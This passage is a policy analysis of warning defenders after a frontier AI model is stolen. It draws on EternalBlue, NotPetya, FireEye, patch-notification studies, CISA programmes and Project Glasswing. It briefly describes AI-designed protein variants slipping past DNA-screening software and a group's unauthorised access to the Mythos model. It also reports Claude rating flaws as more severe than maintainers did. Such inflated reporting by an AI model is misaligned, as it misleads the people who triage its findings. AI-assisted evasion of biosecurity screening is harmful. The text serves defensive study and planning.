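The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, so any criminal could download it. Microsoft said the same day, in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), that it had already fixed most of the published exploits, including four in its March update. It also told reporters that nobody but the press had contacted it about the released materials, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). That seems to conflict with the story of the private tip, though the wording doesn't rule out an earlier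 conversation about the flaw itself.

Defenders therefore had several warnings before the two big attacks.

| Warning | Days before WannaCry (12 May) | Days before NotPetya (27 June) | What a hospital could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-CERT's advice, 16 January | 116 | 162 | Turn off SMB version 1; block SMB traffic at the network's edge |
| Microsoft's fix, 14 March | 59 | 105 | Install it |
| Public dump, 14 April | 28 | 74 | Install the fix, knowing that attackers had the tool |
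| WannaCry itself, 12 May | 0 | 46 | Install the fix, which Microsoft now also offered for Windows XP |

### What the two attacks cost

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread using EternalBlue, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) counted more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. Steinberg and colleagues put the worldwide losses at about $4 billion.

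The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other NHS services. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. The government later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million (Digital Health, 2018). The damage could easily have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way that first evening to stop the worm from locking more machines.

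NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients from the WannaCry worm. If criminals had built the same worm with a stolen model, the theft might still not have met SB 53's threshold of death or bodily injury.

NotPetya did more damage. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software used by about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data. It reached unpatched machines with EternalBlue, then used a second tool, Mimikatz, to read passwords from their memory and log in to other machines, including patched ones. A White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion.

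Much of that loss fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight listed companies that the malware hit directly, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Those companies reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion, and the economists conservatively estimate that their customers lost another $7.3 billion. A customer could have installed every fix and still lost money when its supplier stopped working, which is a good reason to put large suppliers near the top of any warning list.

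### Why so many machines lacked the fix

NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install Microsoft's update. The second came two weeks after the public dump. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed the update at any time in the previous two months.

The Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had followed the advice, and NHS Digital couldn't order them to follow it. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed. Some trusts told the National Audit Office that they had trouble running many different versions of Windows and joining up computer systems after mergers. Others had scanners with Windows XP built in. Only the manufacturers could update these, and their support was often poor. Microsoft had stopped issuing fixes for XP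 by then, so those machines were safe only if isolated from the network.

Crosignani and colleagues write that many companies reportedly put off updates because they feared breaking their other software. Maersk's technology staff had warned about old systems and had planned and budgeted for a safer network, but the company never built it because the work didn't count towards its technology executives' pay.

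A longer lead time helps a hospital that is slowly working through its updates, but does little for one where nobody is checking for them. The clearest evidence is the 46 days between WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry had shown people worldwide how dangerous the flaw was, yet millions of machines still lacked the fix when NotPetya struck.

### What an earlier warning could have changed

If the press accounts are right, the NSA's tip to Microsoft was probably the most valuable warning in the affair. Without it, the Shadow Brokers would have given criminals a tool that worked on fully updated computers, and Microsoft would have had to write a fix during the attacks. Security experts told Reuters that the agency had behaved responsibly. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was less forgiving and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

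The agency could have warned Microsoft sooner. By August 2016 it knew that the Shadow Brokers had some of its tools and claimed to have more. If it had then told Microsoft about its most dangerous Windows flaws, and the fix had taken four months, hospitals would have had nearly five months to install it before WannaCry instead of two. That would have protected some of the hospitals that were slow to update. The scanners running Windows XP would have stayed vulnerable unless Microsoft had also agreed to fix XP, which it no longer supported.

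US-CERT's advice of January 2017 may be more instructive, because it came without any fix. 116 days before the WannaCry attack, US-CERT recommended blocking SMB traffic between internal networks and the internet, and warned that this might cut people off from shared files. The National Audit Office later found that managing the firewalls at that boundary would have guarded NHS organisations against WannaCry, whether or not they had patched their systems. Blocking SMB traffic there wouldn't have kept out NotPetya, which arrived in a software update, but turning off SMB version 1 would have closed one of its two ways of spreading.

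Poor communication on the day of the attack also did harm. Besides the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out of their machines, 46 others reported disruption without being infected. Some of these had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. Later advice sent by email didn't always get through, so staff turned to WhatsApp, which worked well.

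### FireEye tells everyone

On 8 December 2020 FireEye announced that hackers working for a government had stolen its "red team" tools, which it used to test customers' defences by imitating real attackers. SiliconANGLE (2020) reports that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, didn't know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. FireEye put more than 300 countermeasures on a public website and shared them with partners and government agencies. Many were detection rules, which security software uses to recognise a particular program by features of its code or network traffic. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on the warning in its *Alert*, with advice to update exposed software.

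The FBI was already investigating when FireEye disclosed the theft, so an active investigation doesn't always require silence. FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8 per cent after the disclosure, according to *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling* (Sebenius, 2020).

It is harder to judge how promptly FireEye disclosed the theft, because its announcement didn't say when it had detected the attack (RFE/RL, *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected*, 2020). Writing 300 countermeasures takes time, and FireEye may have waited until they were ready.

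Five days later, FireEye made a much bigger disclosure. Its investigators had traced the break-in to a hidden back door in software from SolarWinds, whose products many large organisations used to manage their networks. The same spies had used it to enter US government departments. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and the public the next day. The investigation deserves more credit for this than the first announcement, since FireEye could have found the back door without telling anyone about its tools. The announcement evidently didn't wreck the investigation, but it may have given the intruders five days to hide their tracks elsewhere, which is a real drawback when a thief has broken into more than one place.

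It is hard to tell whether the warning prevented any attacks. No outbreak like WannaCry has been traced to FireEye's tools, but an intelligence service could have used them unnoticed, especially because they relied on known flaws and familiar techniques. For the same reason, the thieves may have had little use for them, and they already had far better access through SolarWinds.

| | NSA and EternalBlue | FireEye |
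|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seven months from the Shadow Brokers' first posts to Microsoft's fix; date of the private warning unknown | Unknown, because FireEye gave no date of detection |
| Audience | Microsoft first; then the public, without mention of a theft | Everyone at once |
| Countermeasure | A fix for the flaw, which many people didn't install | More than 300 countermeasures, and existing fixes for known flaws |
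| Outcome | WannaCry and NotPetya | No known mass outbreak; discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion soon afterwards |

The thefts in this table differed in more than whether the warning was public, so they don't show that public warnings work and private ones fail. The NSA lost a far more dangerous tool than FireEye did, and the thieves published it. FireEye could be open because its tools used no secret flaws, so its announcement taught other attackers very little. If the NSA had announced in August 2016 exactly what EternalBlue did, before Microsoft had a fix, the attacks might have come sooner.

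### When there is nothing to patch

EternalBlue depended on a single flaw that Microsoft could repair, and updated machines were then permanently safe from EternalBlue. A stolen model with strong cyber abilities can look for new flaws in the products of hundreds of companies, so warning any one company could not protect defenders as the NSA's tip to Microsoft did.

The developer can use its own copy to find flaws and get them fixed, but the thief may find different ones with the stolen copy. Suppose the thief finds ten usable flaws, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of having already been fixed through the developer's search. The chance that all ten have been fixed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the thief has about a 65 per cent chance of having at least one that works. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every user installs the fixes. The search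 would still be worth doing, since it would leave the thief with one flaw on average instead of ten.

Detection rules would also be much less useful. FireEye had copies of its stolen tools and could describe them exactly, but a model can write a new program for each attack. The developer could tell defenders how the model tends to behave in tests, such as which steps it takes after entering a network, but a thief could instruct it to act differently.

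The difference is partly one of degree, because thieves also improve stolen tools. The spies Symantec studied combined their stolen tools with an unreported Windows flaw, and extended them to newer versions of Windows within six months. They or their successors were still developing the code in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed that flaw. A capable model would let a thief do this work much faster.

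NotPetya is the better guide to an attack by a stolen model, because patched machines weren't safe from it either. The design of the victim's network limited the damage. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because, according to Crosignani and colleagues, its systems weren't fully connected. At Maersk, which hadn't divided its network, the malware spread from Ukraine around the world and cost about $300 million. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two businesses are very different. Even if network design explains much of the difference, a hospital that learns of a stolen model can't redesign its network in a month.

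A warning about a stolen model could at least ask every hospital to keep an offline copy of its domain controllers, the servers that decide who may log in to what. Maersk had about 150 of these servers, set up to restore one another if one failed. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain. Maersk used it to rebuild its network.

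## Whether warnings change what defenders do

Researchers who warned some computer owners and not others found that warnings help, but that many recipients do nothing. NHS hospitals had two alerts and almost two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry, and many didn't install it. If most defenders react like that, telling them about a stolen model would do little good. The makers of DNA screening software responded much better when they were told privately about a weakness in their own products, probably because they could test for it and repair it.

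### The Heartbleed experiment

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including the secret key that protects its connections. Just over two weeks later, researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere scanned the internet and still found almost 590,000 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices with built-in software, which owners often couldn't update, and looked up 4,648 contact addresses for the rest.

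The researchers randomly divided the contacts into two groups. The first group got an email on 28 April that listed their vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to instructions. The second group got the email on 7 May and served as a control until then. After 24 hours, 20.6 per cent of the first group had started to patch, compared with 10.8 per cent of the second. After eight days, the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 per cent. Within a couple of weeks of the second mailing, both groups had reached about 57 per cent.

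The email got about one extra operator in eight to start fixing their machines within eight days, and even fixing a single machine on the list counted as a start. Roughly two-thirds of the emailed operators who had started by then would have done so anyway. But these operators had already had three weeks of news about Heartbleed. The main thing the email added was probably the list of their own machines, which a warning about a stolen model wouldn't include.

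More than three-quarters of the first group never replied, but 59 per cent of those contacts had patched something after three weeks. A developer that warned 200 hospitals and heard back from 20 shouldn't conclude that the other 180 ignored the warning.

After Heartbleed, operators also had a second, more tedious job. An attacker might already have copied a site's secret key, so the site needed a new key and a new certificate, the file used to verify its identity. Within a month, operators had patched 73 per cent of the machines that were vulnerable two days after the announcement, but only 10 per cent of the vulnerable popular websites had replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14 per cent reused the old key, which left them no safer. Like replacing keys and certificates, most of what a hospital could do about a stolen model takes effort and has an uncertain benefit.

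### The sender and the message

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, warned thousands of network owners about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied how detailed the messages were and whether owners received them directly from the researchers or through a national response team. Direct, detailed messages worked best, but most recipients still took no action, many of the rest fixed only part of the problem, and sending a second message didn't increase patching.

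Warnings often never reach the defender. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) tested warnings using a set of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, but site owners received only 2,064 of them, or 5.8 per cent. Owners who read a report repaired the site about 40 per cent of the time. After a month, about three-quarters of the sites were still vulnerable.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried again with more than 24,000 domains in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, adding telephone calls and social media. Spam filters and distrust of strangers hindered email, and the other channels were no more promising. *Make notifications great again* adds that such problems multiply as the number of warnings grows.

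An unexpected email from a university is a poor model for an ISAC alert, because a hospital has chosen to join its ISAC and knows the sender. That should solve most of the delivery problem, though the 40 per cent figure suggests that many hospitals would read the alert and still not act.

Internet providers can go further and cut a customer off. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,688 customers of one provider whose equipment attackers could use to flood other people's networks. The provider quarantined some customers, restricting their connection until they dealt with the problem or released themselves. Of these, 87 per cent fixed the problem, compared with 76 per cent of customers who only got an email and more than half of those the provider told nothing. The last figure is high partly because some of the vulnerable equipment was only online from time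 to time. A cloud provider could reasonably quarantine a customer who had left a server open, but nobody should quarantine a hospital's network to make it install updates.

### CISA's telephone calls and its list of exploited flaws

CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, also required CISA to start warning organisations about flaws that ransomware gangs use. CISA looks for vulnerable devices on the internet, and its regional staff contact the owners by phone or email, according to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* (2023). They give the owner the device's make, model and internet address, according to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023).

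In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 of these warnings to operators of critical infrastructure. CIO Dive reports that owners then patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline in 852 cases, or 49 per cent. The true effect of the warnings is probably well below 49 per cent, because many owners may have fixed the problem without one, as many of the internet provider's customers did. CISA had no comparison group to measure this, so its result is not necessarily better than the Heartbleed one.

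CISA also publishes a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), flaws that attackers are already using. Listing a flaw should encourage people to fix it sooner, and studies do find a difference, though they disagree about its size. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) found that organisations had resolved half of the listed flaws within 175 days, against 621 days for other flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's, using Bitsight data from February 2026, found medians of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others.

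The list doesn't explain the whole difference. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* notes that CISA adds a flaw only if a remedy exists. Bitsight also found that organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but it found almost no difference for flaws of medium severity.

Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, but for other organisations the list is only advice. CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* reports that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at federal agencies, and by 31 per cent at the state and local bodies and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans. The two groups differ in many other ways, including funding, but the gap suggests that an order achieves more than information alone.

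Patching got worse in 2025. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of listed flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report. CyberScoop adds that the typical organisation had more listed flaws to deal with. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* reports that in any month of 2025, close to 40 per cent of the organisations Moody's studied had a listed flaw that was more than 45 days old.

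Attackers are much quicker than defenders. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A hospital that takes 87 days to install a fix could cut that by a third after a warning, to 58 days, and still finish about seven weeks after most exploitation had started.

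### The repair to DNA screening

In 2023 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began testing whether AI could help someone get past the software that DNA synthesis firms use to screen orders. They used freely available protein-design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones, and one program reportedly caught fewer than a quarter of them.

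The team told the people who make and use the software, and worked with them in confidence for about ten months. After the repair, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The repair was in use before the team published its findings in *Science* in October 2025, and the team released the most sensitive data only to approved applicants. All the tests were done on computers and nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been harmful.

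This is the best example in biology of a private warning that worked. It was easier than warning hospitals, partly because a handful of organisations make the screening software, so one repair protects many synthesis firms. It also helped that the researchers gave those organisations altered sequences to test the repair against, so everyone could see whether it worked.

Ten months is far too long to wait after a theft, because the thief could be placing orders within weeks. Another repair might be faster, since the software makers have done this kind of repair once and the developer could use its own copy of the stolen model to produce new test sequences. The repaired programs might also already catch most of what the model designs.

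### Health alerts and tired readers

Health agencies would need doctors to notice an unusual illness, and doctors already get many alerts. A 2012 review of 49 studies of US drug-safety warnings found that some warnings changed doctors' behaviour quickly, while many took effect late or had no effect.

Sending more alerts can make each one less effective. In a trial in Washington State and Montana, researchers sent public health messages to clinicians and later asked what they remembered. Each additional message a week from local health authorities cut the odds of recalling the researchers' message by about 41 per cent. A clinician with an even chance of remembering it would have a 37 per cent chance with one extra message a week, and 26 per cent with two. The trial tested memory and not treatment, so the effect on patients' care could be smaller or larger.

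People can remember an alert and still fail to act on the information it told them to collect. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked hospitals to check the travel history of patients who might have Ebola. That September a nurse in Dallas asked Thomas Eric Duncan, who had a fever, about his travel and recorded that he had come from Africa. The hospital sent him home anyway. Three days later he came back by ambulance. He died of Ebola, and two nurses who had treated him caught it.

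A developer that knew only that its stolen model was good at biology couldn't say which symptoms to look for. It could only warn people to watch for unusual illness, which would be a less specific instruction than the one the Dallas hospital had. That warning would make more sense to send to the specialists who run disease surveillance than to every emergency doctor in the country.

### How many of Glasswing's flaws have fixes

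After a theft, a developer could use its own copy of the model to look for software flaws. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives some idea of what this could achieve. Selected companies use Claude Mythos to examine their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers.

Flaws have proved easier to find than to fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and counted 629 patches, equal to about 12 per cent of the flaws reported (Anthropic, 2026).

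That percentage is a little unfair to maintainers, because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months, and the proportion would be lower if any of the patches fixed later flaws. Some of the early reports were not independently checked, so some of the unpatched ones may never have needed a patch. Anthropic may also have missed some patches.

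VulnCheck's critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a smaller number, 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger figure is more useful for judging whether people can protect themselves. It also grew faster, from 421 in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by VulnCheck's own researcher. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

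How long a fix takes is less clear. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average probably reflects the ones they got to first. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Volunteer maintainers can't tell what to fix first if nearly every flaw is reported as urgent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He looked into 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the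 maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

The group that handles security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its work from 17 September to 6 October. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) notes that unpaid volunteers do most of this work. The group still watched for emergencies during the break, so an urgent call about a stolen model might have got through, but a batch of 300 ordinary-looking reports would have waited.

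Companies with paid staff fix flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 that it found in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Most of Glasswing's corporate partners have no public count of fixes, so these results may be better than usual. Still, the results support phoning the big browser and operating-system makers first after a theft.

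Volunteer projects would need help as well as a phone call. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy is to suggest fixes where it can and to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. After a theft, there might not be time to go that slowly, so the developer should pick out the few flaws that would do the most damage, check them properly and send working patches, perhaps with engineers to help test them. Users would then have to install the patches. If a patch takes two weeks to write and users take the 107 days that Moody's found for installing an ordinary one, the whole process takes about four months.

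### If ordinary precautions would be enough

A sceptic could reasonably doubt that a theft warning adds much. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Hospitals already know that they should install updates and restrict remote access. If they haven't done so, news of a stolen model may not change much, especially if it arrives among dozens of other alerts.

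John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a related criticism of President Trump's June 2026 order, which offers the government early access to new AI models. He told Insurance Journal that this kind of disclosure "isn't directly actionable like a traditional vulnerability disclosure." Much the same is true of news that someone has stolen a model, because a hospital can't use it to work out which machine to fix.

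But the British finding covers the attacks seen so far, and many of those attackers used cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. An unreleased model might find flaws that nobody else knows about, and hospitals would have no fix to install. Good practice would still limit the damage, for instance by keeping an intruder in one part of the network, but it would protect less completely than it does now.

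Good practice is also less common than the sceptic assumes. Close to 40 per cent of organisations leave a known exploited flaw open for more than 45 days, so a warning could still help many of them. If an alert to 5,000 hospitals worked as well as the Heartbleed email, more than 600 extra hospitals would start work on the problem within eight days. That benefit easily justifies sending an email, provided that it doesn't ruin an investigation.

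Vague alerts to thousands of organisations would probably achieve less than the Heartbleed email did, so the sceptic is largely right about them. This makes it easier to justify delaying a warning to hospitals for a few days while the police have a real chance of recovering the stolen copy. The argument is much weaker for the makers of browsers and DNA screening software, who can't start a repair until somebody tells them what to look for.

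### What a usable warning contains

In the day 0 case, the draft alert for hospitals asked them to install every fix for internet-facing systems within 24 hours, for 30 days. Very few would manage it when the median for exploited flaws is 87 days. A hospital would be more likely to act on a message like this one, from a sender it already knows:

> The remote-access gateway at your main site has a flaw that attackers are using. Please install the manufacturer's update by 6 p.m. on Thursday, or disconnect the gateway until you can. If you need help, ring me on this number. We will check the gateway again on Friday.

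The message specifies the machine, one action, a deadline and a fallback for a hospital that can't install the update. The Friday check is worth including because people often fix only part of a problem and rarely write back. The sender should also keep such messages for serious cases, since hospitals will give the fifth one in a month less attention.

CISA's warning programme could send messages of this kind now, if it has enough staff left, starting with the products the stolen model attacks best. For flaws that have no fix yet, CISA would have to recommend a general precaution, such as keeping an offline copy of the domain controllers. A software maker or a DNA screening company also needs an account of the weakness, examples to test against and an engineer at the AI developer who will answer questions.

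The hospital message doesn't mention a stolen model, so the FBI would have little reason to hold it back on day 1.

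## Whether a public announcement would attract more attackers

An announcement that someone has stolen a dangerous model would reach people who might want a copy, as well as people who could help stop the thief. It would probably attract few new attackers if the model's abilities were well known and the thief was keeping the weights. The danger would be much greater if the model was secret and the thief was selling it. Much of that danger comes from details that the public doesn't need and the developer can leave out.

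### What an announcement could reveal

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that comes from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already known. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a public warning about one of them shortens the search. Bostrom distinguishes this from a data hazard, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A developer could create an attention hazard by announcing a theft, even without giving away any technical details.

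The announcement could reveal that the model exists, that it can do something dangerous, that a copy has been stolen and may be for sale, and that the developer is vulnerable to theft. Different people would find each of these facts useful. A criminal gang might look for the seller, and another thief might target the same developer. Someone with a grudge and an interest in poisons might conclude that AI is good at helping with them, and start with the public models.

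### The memo on the Kabul computer

The best-known evidence for attention hazards comes from al-Qaeda's computer files. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul. Looters had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them, according to ArtsJournal (2004). The *Journal* reported that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

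One file was a message of 15 April 1999 from Zawahiri to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons, and wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them from available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which reproduces the message, suggests he may have had William Cohen, then US defence secretary, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

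This was a private message between two leaders who had no obvious reason to mislead each other, so it is good evidence that public warnings can give attackers ideas. But Zawahiri may not have known the whole story, or may not have told it. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda also had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the structure it formalised in the early 1990s. Zawahiri was also arguing for a weapons programme, which would be more persuasive if the enemy feared it.

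One memo also can't show how often warnings have this effect. Other groups may have heard Cohen's warning and kept making ordinary bombs, and there would be no memo to show it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) also cites al-Qaeda as an example, but its source is a 2002 magazine article that probably drew on the same computer. The paper adds an older case, in which the Geneva protocol against biological weapons convinced Japan that Western powers thought such weapons were useful.

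Al-Qaeda's programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and never produced a weapon. Its first microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the United States invaded Afghanistan. Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to succeed, but al-Qaeda had trouble finding a good one. Its failure is less reassuring now than it was in 2001, because a stolen model could supply some of a specialist's advice, although it could not supply the anthrax.

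### Attacks after a software flaw becomes public

Computer security has far more data. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Part of that rise may come from better counting, because antivirus companies can't write a detection rule for a flaw they don't know about, but better counting is unlikely to explain all of it.

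Disclosure may change the timing of attacks more than their number. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and spread to more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the LSE, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that these attacks also ended sooner, which suggests that defenders had responded faster. There is less hope of ending attacks sooner after a model is stolen, because nobody can fix a stolen model.

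Attackers also can't follow up everything they hear about. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the companies in Project Glasswing. With Claude Mythos, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access. But the number of those companies' flaws that attackers exploited within three months did not change detectably, relative to other large firms. Exploited flaws are rare, so the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller increase. Mosk thinks the pattern fits attackers with limited capacity who pick the most rewarding targets. This is some reassurance about announcing one more software flaw among thousands, but less about announcing the theft of a frontier model, which would be major news.

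The details of such studies deserve some caution. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded date of exploitation, but for 1,041 of them the date was only a day when a catalogue had listed or imported a large batch. Counts of internet traffic can include probes that are not hostile. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) reports that researchers as well as attackers rushed to probe for Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from December 2021.

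Still, publishing a flaw clearly tends to make attacks happen sooner. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of announcing a theft, because attackers learn from a published flaw what to attack and often how, but they can't use news of a stolen model until they find a copy.

### The LLaMA leak and the Mythos group

People can find a copy quickly once somebody shares one. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Soon after, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. The full model was online within days of its release, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). By 10 March a programmer had released llama.cpp, free software that let people run the smaller versions on ordinary computers.

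The LLaMA leak shows how fast volunteers will spread a model and make it easier to use. It is weaker evidence about attention hazards, because people got LLaMA through the link, and a statement from Meta would have added little once the link was circulating. Two senators wrote in a letter that they feared people would use the model for spam, fraud and malware (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), but LLaMA was too weak for the leak to show what criminals would do to get a frontier model.

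A 2026 case looks more like an attention hazard at first. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a handful of people in a private online forum accessed the restricted model without permission, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from information hackers had taken from another company.

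Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes reports that the Discord group already hunted for unreleased models and had accessed others at Anthropic, so it might have found Mythos without the announcement. The members used the model without copying its weights, and reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. But if they had read that a stolen copy was circulating, some of them would surely have looked for it.

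### Whether there is a secret to protect

An announcement would tell attackers little new about the cyber abilities of a public model, because developers advertise dangerous abilities themselves. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the promotion "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI later publicised Astra's cyber abilities too. If someone stole either model, an announcement would reveal only the theft. But announcing the theft of an unreleased model could also reveal a skill at biology that nobody outside the company knew about.

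Skilled states wouldn't need a public announcement, since their spies already target AI companies. Lewis and colleagues argue more generally that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know any easily discovered fact, so publishing it does little harm and may help defenders. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an obvious idea can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it. The main danger of an announcement is therefore that it would inform criminals and small groups. Few of them could steal weights from a frontier developer, but some could afford to buy a stolen copy.

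The secret may not last. Reporters knew about Mythos before its launch because Anthropic had left details in a publicly accessible database. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer caught denying a theft would probably draw more attention to the model than one that had announced the theft in a dull statement. But even a few weeks of secrecy would give browser makers time to fix some flaws before interest in the model surged.

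Secrecy can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins didn't seem to work against it. This restricted who could study the toxin, and when other laboratories later received samples, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. A developer could similarly misjudge its stolen model, but it could ask a few outside specialists to check its tests without telling the public.

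### When the hazard is large

Suppose a public announcement attracts enough new attackers to raise the expected harm by a fraction a. Suppose it also reaches defenders whom private warnings missed, and they prevent a share b of the harm. The announcement reduces expected harm only if (1 + a)(1 − b) is less than 1, or equivalently, if a is less than b/(1 − b).

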